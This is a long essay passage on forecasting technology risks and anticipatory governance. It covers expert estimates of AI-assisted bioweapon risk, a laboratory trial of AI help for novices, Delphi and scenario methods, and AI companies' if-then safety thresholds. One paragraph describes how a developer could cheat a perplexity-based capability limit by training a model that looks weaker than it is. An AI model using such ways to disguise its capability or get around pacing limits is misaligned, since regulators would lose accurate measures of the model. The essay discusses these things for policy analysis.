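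The experts were more hopeful about protection. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert expected a yearly risk of 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their best models' weights private and stopped users from bypassing safeguards, and if the law made companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. The 0.4% is a reduction from 1.25%, not from the 1.5% given for a different imagined situation, though many news readers might confuse the two.

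The probabilities themselves are almost impossible to check. A year without such an epidemic has a 99.7% chance if the yearly risk is 0.3% and a 98.5% chance if it is 1.5%, so a 2028 without one would barely help to tell the two estimates apart. Even a whole century without an epidemic would have a 22% chance if the yearly risk were 1.5%. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts this with computer security, where experts can test their judgement against decades of recorded attacks. There is practically no record of sophisticated modern attacks with biological weapons.

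The 1.5% was also an answer to a hypothetical question, so it does not show that the risk rose fivefold on the day o3 passed the test. The experts had to guess how a high score would change what people could do in a laboratory, and that guess can be tested.

### The Active Site trial

Earlier experiments had mostly tested planning. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes one in which researchers at the RAND Corporation asked groups of people to plan a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with an LLM as well. The plans made with an LLM did not score significantly higher. But the experiment did not test laboratory skills, and it used models from 2023.

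Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, then ran a much larger trial in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Over eight weeks, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that resemble steps in making a virus (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Of these, 77 were chosen at random to use the internet and the leading AI models, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

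The three main tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a type of virus used in gene therapy. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the group with AI, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they took about six days less. They also got further through the steps of most tasks. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in an analysis they devised afterwards, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62.

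Participants struggled to get accurate help with DNA assembly, where the models often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. People who used AI more did not do better. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less confident in it, while those without it became more convinced that they were missing something.

The trial is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completing the three tasks. Unlike an attacker, participants were given a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials. But an attacker could work for longer than eight weeks and might be better at using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

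Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict the outcome. They were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. These were the median forecasts of how many participants would complete the three main tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
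|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts fell between the other two groups. Virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, but there were only 17 of them, so the gap could partly be due to chance. All three groups expected AI to help much more than it did.

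The same kinds of people expected AI to take years longer than it did to pass the virology test, but overestimated how much it would help beginners. Hong and colleagues suggest that a beginner may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, whereas the tests use questions written by experts.

The forecasters had overestimated the AI group's success fivefold. After seeing the result, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Such a small change may be reasonable, because their definition of such an outbreak included accidental laboratory leaks and outbreaks costing $1 trillion, and the beginners' failure is weak evidence about the danger from trained biologists.

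Parry and colleagues also report that the median estimate would rise to 0.7% if, in a repeat of the trial, 25% of people with AI succeeded, against 5% without it. Officials could watch for such a result. Participants' revised forecasts put the AI group's success rate at 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat.

Evidence from 2026 shows bigger effects on work done at a computer. In one experiment, beginners with AI were about four times as accurate on biology questions as beginners without it, and beat experts on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible. In Anthropic's tests of its Claude Mythos Preview model, biologists with doctorates averaged 0.64 out of 1 on planning tasks related to biological catastrophes with AI, and 0.37 with the internet alone. Even their best plans contained flaws. No comparable laboratory trial has tested experienced biologists, who can recognise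 a model's mistakes better than beginners can.

Researchers are looking for cheaper ways to keep estimates up to date. Some want to use LLMs to imitate panels of experts, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), but it remains unclear how anyone would check the answers, and human experts already disagree. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. That range narrowed considerably after participants saw the trial result and one another's forecasts.

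### What people foresee well and what they don't

Warnings have been most reliable about what kind of harm could occur and how. Deane was right that breathing sharp mineral dust injures the lungs, and the programmers were right that two-digit years would cause errors. Even so, a mechanism observed in one setting still has to be checked in the setting of concern. Saccharin did cause cancer in rats, but in a way that does not seem to apply to people.

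Warnings have been much less reliable about when harm would occur. In 1976, two theories of influenza both predicted an epidemic that never came. More recently, AI soon passed a test that experts on AI and biology had expected it to pass at least five years later. The size of harms has also been hard to judge, and people have both underestimated and overestimated it. When Deane warned about asbestos, she did not know that it caused cancer, while some people who warned about the Year 2000 bug wrongly expected ordinary life to break down.

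Human behaviour has probably been the hardest part to predict. Lawmakers in 1931 could not have known that inspectors would hardly enforce their rules, and few people expected beginners with access to some of the best AI models to find YouTube more helpful.

A government can use a credible explanation of how a technology could cause harm to decide which dangers to prepare for, but it should not base its whole budget or timetable on one forecast. Each step between a technology and a disaster needs its own evidence. For the risk of AI-assisted epidemics, a test score is evidence of how well a model answers questions, and a laboratory trial is evidence of what people can do with it. Neither shows whether anyone would try to start an epidemic, or whether health services would contain one.

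## How anticipatory governance is practised

The timing and size of a technology's harms are hard to foresee, so some researchers and officials try to build the ability to manage a technology before they know exactly what they will have to manage. They call this anticipatory governance. The political scientist David Guston, in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), defines it as a "broad-based capacity extended through society" to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". The last condition comes from Collingridge's dilemma, which is that people often learn about a technology's harms only after it has become hard to change.

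*Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology*, a 2008 handbook chapter by Barben, Fisher, Selin and Guston, divides the work into three activities: foresight, public engagement and integration. Public engagement brings scientists and citizens together so that each learns what the other knows and values. In integration, social scientists and philosophers work alongside scientists and engineers, often in the laboratory.

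They argued that the three activities depend on one another. Citizens need scenarios to discuss, scenario writers need scientists to correct their mistakes, and scientists need to hear what citizens care about early enough to change their research.

Guston (2010), in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, distinguishes anticipation from prediction, tracing the word to Latin roots meaning to take possession of something beforehand. He also wants to widen a debate that is often limited to going ahead with a technology or banning it. The options in between include licences, liability rules, technical standards, testing, codes of conduct and public protest, as well as the choices scientists make in the laboratory.

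Leon Fuerth, a former national security adviser to Vice President Al Gore, separately used the term "anticipatory governance" in 2009 for a reform of government. He wanted officials to connect foresight to policymaking, collect feedback on how policies were working, and stay flexible enough to change them. His version starts within government, unlike Guston's, which starts in universities and laboratories.

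### Four working methods

Horizon scanning is a regular search for early signs of important developments. A small team reads research papers, patents and funding announcements, discards what is familiar or implausible, asks specialists about the rest, and sends officials a short list. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) examined 129 such exercises from 2020 to 2025. According to the OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning*, early signals are difficult to interpret. Shor's 1994 paper on breaking codes with a quantum computer proved important, but many exciting papers lead nowhere, and it can be hard to tell the two kinds apart in their first year.

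Scenario writers start with a decision somebody has to make. They list the forces that could affect it, separate the fairly predictable from the uncertain, and write contrasting stories in which the uncertain forces turn out differently. Then they ask how each option would fare in each story, as the British Foresight directorate did with infrastructure. Guston's colleagues used a related method to write short scenes about future nanotechnology. They drew the scenes from scientific literature and had researchers in the field remove technical errors before students discussed them. While doing this, they realised that nobody had a well-developed account of what makes a scenario plausible, and in November 2009 they held an international workshop on that question.

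In a Delphi survey, experts answer a questionnaire without knowing who else is taking part. The organisers summarise the answers, send the summary back and invite everyone to reconsider, usually for two or more rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. The answers often move closer together, as they did when forecasters of human-caused epidemics saw one another's estimates, but the group can still be wrong.

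Technology assessment is the study of what a technology can do, whom it might affect, and what a government could do about it. Experts can carry it out alone or with members of the public. In 2017 more than 70 residents of Phoenix, Arizona, among them nurses, students and retirees, spent an afternoon discussing how cities should respond to extreme weather such as heat waves. Local and state decision-makers moved between their tables, according to *Need Public Policy for Human Gene Editing, Heatwaves, or Asteroids* in Issues in Science and Technology.

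| Method | What it produces | Who typically uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon scanning | A short list of developments to watch | Ministries, research funders, security agencies |
| Scenarios | Several possible futures in which to test a decision | Planners in government and business |
| Delphi survey | A range of expert judgements, with reasons | Researchers and officials who lack firm data |
| Technology assessment | A report on likely effects and policy options | Parliaments and regulators |

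The choice of method also depends on the stage a policy has reached. *Strategic intelligence tools for emerging technology governance* (Robinson and Doherty, 2025) is an OECD guide for officials who are new to these tools. It covers horizon scanning, scenarios, both kinds of technology assessment, and text mining, which uses software to look for patterns in thousands of papers and patents.

According to SwissCore's *Governance of Emerging Technologies*, a summary of the guide, all of these methods help while officials are deciding what problem they face. Scanning and text mining are of little use for designing the policy itself, because they show what is happening in a field, not how a rule would work. Text mining and assessment with the public become especially valuable again once a policy is in force and officials need to check whether the technology has moved on.

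### Nanotechnology in the United States

The most ambitious attempt to use these methods together was in nanotechnology, the control of matter at a scale of millionths of a millimetre, where materials can behave differently than they do in bulk. President Bill Clinton launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) in 2000. In December 2003 President George W. Bush signed a research act that gave the initiative a legal basis and set unusual conditions on its funding. The programme had to fund research on how nanotechnology affects society and bring such concerns into laboratory research. The large research centres that the US National Science Foundation funded had to address them too. The act also called for regular public input and named citizens' panels as one way to get it.

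The foundation first planned a single centre for this work, costing about $13 million. It then split the award, giving $6.2 million to Arizona State University and $5 million to the University of California, Santa Barbara, for 2005 to 2010. Guston's team at Arizona State had proposed four research themes and had to drop two.

The Arizona centre held three scenario workshops. One was for a laboratory developing a tabletop device that would scan blood, urine or saliva for signs of disease before a patient had symptoms. Guston writes that the researchers changed the focus of their work afterwards. A second workshop helped a group that hoped to turn sunlight into liquid fuel. In the third, the centre's staff imagined the future of anticipatory governance.

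The centre trained ten doctoral students to work inside laboratories in North America, Western Europe and East Asia, with twenty laboratory studies planned in total. The students' role was to observe the scientists and discuss their decisions with them. According to Guston, typical results included scientists thinking more about the wider effects of their choices, changing how they worked, and staying in contact with the student.

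This is encouraging, but it comes from a man whose centre ran the studies, and he does not say how many laboratories changed or what they did differently. Even if all twenty had changed a great deal, they would have been a tiny part of the field.

### The citizens' forum of 2008

In March 2008 the centre and its partners held the first National Citizens' Technology Forum, on using nanotechnology and related technologies to enhance human abilities such as memory, strength and lifespan. Hamlett, Cobb and Guston (2008) report in *National Citizens' Technology Forum* that the organisers recruited volunteers through newspaper and internet advertisements at six sites, from New Hampshire to California. They chose 74 people who roughly matched the population, though they were somewhat more liberal and better educated, and paid each of them $500.

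The participants filled in a questionnaire, read a 61-page background document and met at their own sites for a weekend. During the month they joined nine two-hour online sessions with people from the other sites and put questions to experts, including a philosopher and a specialist in medical regulation. On a second weekend the group at each site wrote its own recommendations, and the participants answered the questionnaire again.

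All six groups doubted that existing regulation would be effective. Some wanted a new agency, while others wanted a stronger Food and Drug Administration. Five wanted research funders to prioritise treating disease over enhancement. The share of participants who were at least somewhat certain that the benefits of enhancement would exceed the risks fell from 82% to 66%, a change of about a dozen people. According to Participedia, a database of public participation projects, the share with no opinion on the technologies fell from 55% to 3%.

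Most participants still favoured publicly funded research, though support weakened. This is useful evidence against the fear that people will reject a new technology once they learn about its risks. It is weaker evidence of what Americans in general would conclude, because the participants were volunteers who could spend a month on the subject.

There is little sign that the forum changed policy. *The U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum on Human Enhancement*, a later book chapter, confirms that the forum had no formal link to anyone's decisions. Guston arranged a briefing for the congressional nanotechnology caucus on 9 March 2009, and the Colorado participants wrote an open letter asking their representatives to listen.

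Participants came away more confident in their ability to discuss such questions but less inclined to agree that policymakers listen to people like them. Powell, Delborne and Colin (2011), in *Beyond Engagement Exercises*, found that most participants thought of the forum as a research project and expected it to have little political effect. Philbrick and Barandiaran (2009), in *The National Citizens' Technology Forum*, defend the forum modestly, as proof that such an exercise can work across three time zones and suits American political habits.

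Public participation had some effect on the programme's own planning. The NNI reports that recommendations from a 2006 workshop on public participation guided the officials who drew up its strategic plans. Guston also lists talks with several federal agencies and help with a long-term plan for the city of Phoenix. However, meeting with officials falls well short of changing a rule, and Guston asked who would organise a forum "with the goal of directly influencing policy". The foundation's programme that funded the two centres was already due to end.

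### Bodies with a permanent role

The American forum copied a Danish method, the consensus conference, in which a panel of citizens questions experts and then agrees on recommendations. The Danish Board of Technology, a public body that served the parliament, organised the conferences and, as Hamlett and colleagues describe, helped to communicate the results to MPs, the press and the public.

The Danish Board of Technology held its first consensus conference in 1987, on gene technology in industry and agriculture. The citizens on the panel advised against funding genetic engineering of animals, and parliament excluded such work from the national biotechnology research programme. Parliament withdrew the board's permanent statutory status in 2012, and the board became an independent foundation.

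Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993. Its members, all MPs, study long-term developments, including new technologies. Once each parliamentary term, the government submits a report on the future, and the committee drafts parliament's reply. Ministers therefore have to set out a long-term view and answer questions about it. The committee's effect on particular laws is harder to trace, partly because it does not normally handle bills.

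### When "if" turns into "then"

Another criticism is that people who imagine future technologies are working on the wrong problems. In *If and Then*, the philosopher Nordmann (2007) described a pattern he saw throughout the ethics of nanotechnology. A sentence begins with "if" and a remote possibility, then ends with a consequence that seems to demand action now, as though the possibility were already on its way. For example, "If we could stop ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment is like murder" is a fair hypothetical, but it turns into the claim that anyone who doubts research on immortality is letting people die.

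One of Nordmann's examples concerned paralysed patients who spelled out words on a computer using electrodes. Their speed rose from 2 bits of information a minute in 2002 to 40 a few years later. According to the draft minutes of a workshop, they might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann objected that a few years of improvement do not establish a law of growth, and that expressing thoughts may be a different task from slowly choosing letters.

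Nordmann accused Nick Bostrom of reversing the burden of proof. Bostrom had argued that, since nobody could be sure human-level AI would not exist by 2050, it was important to consider that it might. Nordmann contrasted this with global warming, where people first made sure the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it.

Nordmann's main worry was that ethical attention is scarce. Others answered that it is better to raise an irrelevant concern than to be unprepared. Nordmann and Rip (2009) replied in *Mind the gap revisited* that this ignores the problems people neglect in the meantime. For instance, ethicists were discussing implants that could read thoughts while largely overlooking deep-brain stimulation, an existing treatment for Parkinson's disease that can also alter patients' moods and even their personalities. Nordmann and Rip added that ethicists make an extravagant promise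 more believable by debating it, which may be why its promoters so readily invite them to do so.

The Arizona centre gives this argument some support. When its grant shrank, it dropped two themes, including environmental health and safety. It kept human identity and enhancement, and enhancement became the subject of its national forum. Guston wanted the centre to extend the discussion beyond conventional studies of risk, and other researchers were investigating whether nanoparticles are toxic. But the citizens in the forum spent a month on a distant prospect while nanomaterials were already on sale.

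The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied that a ban on speculation would leave science without ethical guidance and would exclude some of the most important work in ethics. She argued that people should work on whatever would protect or produce the most value, not on whichever scenarios are most likely, so an unlikely outcome can deserve attention if it is bad enough. The cost-loss rule uses the same reasoning and has the same weakness when the catastrophe is very unlikely.

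Others defended speculation. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* argues that it can bring out values that people would otherwise ignore, suggest new ways to frame a problem, and raise new questions. Grunwald took a middle position. He held that speculation has a place in thinking about future technologies, provided that people are clear about how much they know, but that it is exploratory philosophy and should not be presented as applied ethics, which advises on actual decisions.

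Some of the speculation Nordmann criticised has held up better than he might have expected. In 2023 researchers at Stanford University reported that a woman who could no longer speak clearly had used a brain implant to communicate at 62 words a minute. That is well under half the speed of conversation, so the workshop's prediction was right about the direction but too early. Governments now have to deal with AI systems like the one that found the flaw in HAWK, so it was worth thinking about advanced AI in 2007.

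Nordmann's criticism is still a useful check on speculative arguments. Anyone who argues from a possible future should explain credibly how it could come about and name the present problem that will get less attention as a result. The warning about mirror bacteria meets the first requirement fairly well, but a call to prepare for immortality does not.

### The OECD framework

Governments have since taken up the language of anticipatory governance. Ministers from OECD countries welcomed the OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024), which has five elements:

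1. **Guiding values.** Governments decide which values a technology should serve, such as safety or human rights, and apply them from the first research funding onwards.
2. **Strategic intelligence.** Officials scan for new technologies, diagnose which ones need attention, and then assess those more thoroughly with experts and the public.
3. **Stakeholder engagement.** Companies, researchers and citizens take part early, with care that the loudest interests do not dominate.
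4. **Agile regulation.** Regulators review their rules often, try new products under supervision, and use voluntary standards alongside the law.
5. **International cooperation.** Countries share evidence and develop common principles and technical standards.

The second and third elements are close to Guston's foresight and engagement, and integration remains mainly as advice to encourage research across disciplines. The purpose has changed more. Guston wrote about managing technologies, while the OECD wants governments to both promote innovation and control risks. These aims can conflict, and the five elements include no guidance on which should take priority.

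The mix also depends on the technology. The OECD notes that the risks and benefits of quantum computing are still more speculative than those of synthetic biology, where industrial production has begun. Regulators already have rules for medicine and biosafety, so the work there may consist of filling gaps.

The OECD has turned the framework into practical tools, according to its *Anticipatory governance of emerging technologies*. One is a toolkit for neurotechnology (devices that monitor or influence the brain), with actions and examples under 13 goals. Another, developed with the World Health Organization, helps officials assess new health technologies. These tools make the work easier to begin, but they are advisory, and a government can welcome the framework without hiring anyone to carry it out.

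### A Delphi survey on European AI governance

European experts raised that problem about the European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems mainly according to the risks of their use. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, ran a policy Delphi, a version of the method that aims to map disagreements instead of producing one agreed forecast. They tested their questions at a meeting in Brussels, then invited 203 experts from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. Of the 29 who took part, 22 answered the first questionnaire in April and May 2024, 19 answered the second in May and June, and 12 answered both.

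In the first round participants rated how probable and how desirable various developments were, from 1 (very unlikely or undesirable) to 5 (very likely or desirable). These were some of the average ratings:

| Development | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| AI develops too fast for governments to keep up over ten years | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| Strong global AI governance exists by the end of the decade | 2.9 | 4.4 |
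| The EU creates new ways for citizens to take part, such as panels | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| The European AI Office becomes a powerful enforcer within five years | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Safety concerns lead to severe restrictions on larger AI models | 2.7 | 3.3 |

The experts had limited hopes for the measures they wanted most, which Ojanen and colleagues call a desirability-probability gap. Many participants praised citizen participation in their comments, but it came last when they ranked five priorities for AI governance, although the totals were close.

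In the second round, participants rated six ways to keep the AI Act useful as the technology changed. Giving enough resources to national authorities and the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for general-purpose AI, ranked highest, and about 84% of participants considered this somewhat or very important. Updating the law through secondary legislation came next, at 78%. Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision, came last, although half the participants thought them important. Four-fifths disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on industry to regulate itself.

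These answers are in tension with the OECD's fourth element, which recommends both sandboxes and voluntary standards. The panel also included only two industry participants in the first round and one in the second. Ojanen and colleagues accept that this may have increased the panel's faith in formal regulation, but they think it matters less for the finding on enforcement because companies also want legal certainty. That is plausible, though officials from the Commission and the European Parliament made up about a quarter of each round, and officials seldom oppose resources for enforcement.

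The survey also differed from the usual Delphi method in two ways. New people could join in the second round, which brought in more views. The organisers also did not send back the detailed results, so participants could not revise their answers after seeing the others' reasons. The process was closer to two linked opinion surveys than to a group working through its disagreements.

Even so, the experts' emphasis on enforcement fits the American experience. Arizona State organised a good discussion among 74 citizens, but no agency was responsible for acting on their recommendations. Europe has the law, but it is unclear whether the authorities can apply it and keep it up to date. Ojanen and colleagues fear that the Commission's 2025 proposal to simplify EU digital laws could remove some of the enforcement tools the authorities would need.

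## Thresholds that trigger safeguards

Legislators usually have to write rules for a new technology before they know what it will be able to do. They can handle this with an if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated measure if the technology reaches a threshold, which is a level of capability or risk set in advance. Most existing if-then commitments for AI began with companies.

A complete commitment specifies a capability, a test for it, the measure that follows, and the body that decides whether the technology has reached the threshold. For example, under a rule for desktop DNA printers, the maker of a machine that can print accurate strands more than 5,000 letters long might be allowed to sell it only to licensed laboratories. An independent laboratory would test the machine on twenty sequences, and the health ministry would decide whether the result meets the threshold. Without an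 agreed test, the maker could argue for years about what "accurate" means. The ministry would make the decision so that the maker does not judge its own machine.

Because the rule contains no date, an official who expects such machines in 2028 and another who expects them in 2045 can support the same text. If the machines never arrive, no customer has to apply for a licence. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, compare the tests in such commitments to tripwires. Britain's national risk assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a yearly chance below one in 100,000. An if-then rule can cover those risks because people don't have to agree on when they will arise or how likely they are.

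Some forecasting is still needed when a safeguard takes time to set up. Suppose the danger begins at 5,000 letters, the ministry needs 18 months to set up licensing, and the longest printable strand doubles in length every year. In 18 months the length would grow about 2.8 times, so the ministry must start when machines reach about 1,750 letters. If the length doubles every six months, it would grow eightfold, and the ministry must start at 625. The people writing the rule therefore need some idea of how fast the capability is growing, unless they set up the licensing system early and leave it unused until it is needed.

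### The pause on recombinant DNA

Biologists tried something similar in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University had planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and carry the genes into people, so Berg postponed the experiment.

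In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The scientists acknowledged that their concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Researchers generally observed the pause, although no law required it.

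In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace a voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead if the containment matched the estimated hazard. Containment could be physical, such as airlocks and sealed cabinets, or biological, meaning bacteria so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory.

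In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines on recombinant DNA for the researchers it funded. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. At EK2, no more than one bacterium in 100 million should be able to preserve the inserted DNA outside its special growing conditions. A researcher inserting random fragments of DNA from monkeys or apes could use a P3 laboratory with EK3 bacteria or a P4 laboratory with EK2 bacteria. Fragments from fish or frogs needed only P2 and EK2. The guidelines banned some experiments, including work with the gene for botulinum toxin.

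These levels were guesses, and the NIH revised them as evidence came in. Specialists who met in 1977 concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a germ that could cause an epidemic. NIH scientists then put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in mice into the bacteria, exposed mice to them, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH began relaxing the guidelines at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary laboratory precautions.

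The graded scheme let officials move an experiment down a level without giving up control of the rest. But the guidelines were a condition of federal grants, so they did not bind private companies, although many chose to follow them.

The most serious criticism was about who had made the decisions. The organisers chose the people who came to Asilomar, and left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause. The scientists were experts on the hazard, but many of them also wanted to do the experiments.

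Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did get a say. In 1976 the city council halted some of the planned work at Harvard and MIT and appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse and a structural engineer. After hearing evidence for months, the board recommended in early 1977 that the work go ahead with a few extra safeguards. That was close to what the scientists had decided, so involving the public delayed the researchers by some months but did not stop their work.

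### Three companies and one threshold

AI companies began publishing if-then commitments in 2023. ARC Evals, a testing organisation now called METR, helped Anthropic write a Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*. Google DeepMind followed in 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic loosely modelled its "AI Safety Levels" on laboratory biosafety levels, which are closely related to P1 to P4.

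All three companies have a threshold for AI that helps people make biological or chemical weapons. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) with OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's of September 2025:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the model would help | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Novices with a basic relevant background | Attackers with low to medium resources |
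| How much help counts | Significant help in making or obtaining, and using, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | Meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Enough help, in set scenarios, to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| What the company then does | Filters dangerous requests, controls who is exempt from the filters, keeps testing them, and protects the model's weights | Puts strong safeguards in place before release, and secures the weights | Reviews the case for safety before release, and secures the weights |

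Because companies word their thresholds differently, a model could reach one company's threshold and fall short of another's, even if everyone accepted the same test results. OpenAI measures a model against the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If it used today's internet, which is full of rival chatbots, each new model would add only a little and might never reach the threshold. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on expected harm, which requires estimating how many people would attempt an attack. Mengesha and colleagues point out that published thresholds differ substantially and that nobody can reliably confirm when a model has crossed one.

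The tests are the weakest part of the commitments. Anthropic now writes that it cannot specify far in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. It wants developers to make a strong argument that their systems are safe, and it accepts that developers may differ widely on what counts as a good one. This flexibility suits a field in which models soon outgrow any fixed test, but it also gives the company more room to reach the answer it prefers.

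In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits for all developers based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think such a limit would be harder to cheat than an argument for safety, but still possible to cheat. For example, they say a developer could train an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and so seem weaker than it was. They favour other ways of slowing development.

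### Two decisions made without proof

Anthropic first applied the stronger safeguards attached to its biological-weapons threshold on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. In one of its tests, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans by people with only the internet scored 25% on average, and plans by people who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic had ruled out that any earlier model had crossed the threshold. It could not rule this out for Opus 4, though it did not conclude that the model had crossed it.

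Anthropic added separate AI filters that scanned requests and answers as they appeared and blocked a narrow range of material useful for making such weapons. It also set up more than a hundred security controls to protect the model's weights, including a requirement that two people approve access and a limit on how fast data could leave its secure systems. Because the weight files are very large, this limit would slow a thief's copying and give staff time to notice.

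OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company treated the system as having reached OpenAI's "High" level for biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, used two layers of automated checks to monitor all conversations, and could suspend the accounts of people who misused the system.

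Both companies acted on potential harm without proof, and had good reason to. A mistake would mostly have meant blocking some honest biologists' questions, and either company could have loosened its filters later. The disappointing results of the Active Site trial suggest that the safeguards may have been premature, though the trial was too small to settle the matter.

The companies wrote the thresholds, ran the tests and judged the results. Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic changed its security standard so that its safeguards no longer had to withstand its most sophisticated insiders. The change may have been a sensible clarification, but it shows how easily a company can adjust a standard it will soon have to meet. The Federation of American Scientists had pointed out that Anthropic's original threshold, a "substantial" increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, didn't specify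 how large an increase that was. Safeguards cost money, so a company has a reason to interpret such words in its own favor.

A more recent threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic regards it as met if its models could replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or if it observes "or expects" AI to progress twice as fast as before, plausibly because of automation. For example, if developers' models normally improve each year by the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power, doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, an 81-fold increase.

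*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a share filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic said it had reached this threshold. The company based the decision on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about the direction of the company's research. Treating an expected crossing as a crossing usefully allows for lead time, but it makes the decision almost impossible for outsiders to check because the evidence consists of the company's own expectations.

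### Promises to stop

In its original policy, Anthropic also promised to pause developing its models or delay releasing them whenever it could not provide the safeguards that the next level required. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger, and reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as an attempt to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

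Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast the technology advanced, and the careful company would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic therefore keeps two lists of measures. The first contains those it plans to take whatever its rivals do. The second contains more ambitious measures that it recommends to the whole industry, though it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to match the second list if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

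Critics thought Anthropic had broken its promise to pause. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some people concluded that no company's safety commitments were worth anything, and many expected Anthropic to do little that would interfere with its business. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the pause promise had been part of the first version. Anthropic knew then that it had competitors, so it could have made the same argument about rivals in 2023 that it made in 2026. The difference in 2026 was that the company was closer to having to keep the promise. Still, a promise that managers no longer intend to keep misleads the public, and it was better to withdraw it openly.

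Rivals' behaviour also affects the other two frameworks. Since April 2025, OpenAI has allowed itself to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as it says so publicly. It still commits to halting development of a model that reaches its highest level, "Critical", until it has worked out which safeguards would be enough. Google DeepMind describes its security levels as recommendations to the whole industry because they would protect society only if other developers adopted similar ones.

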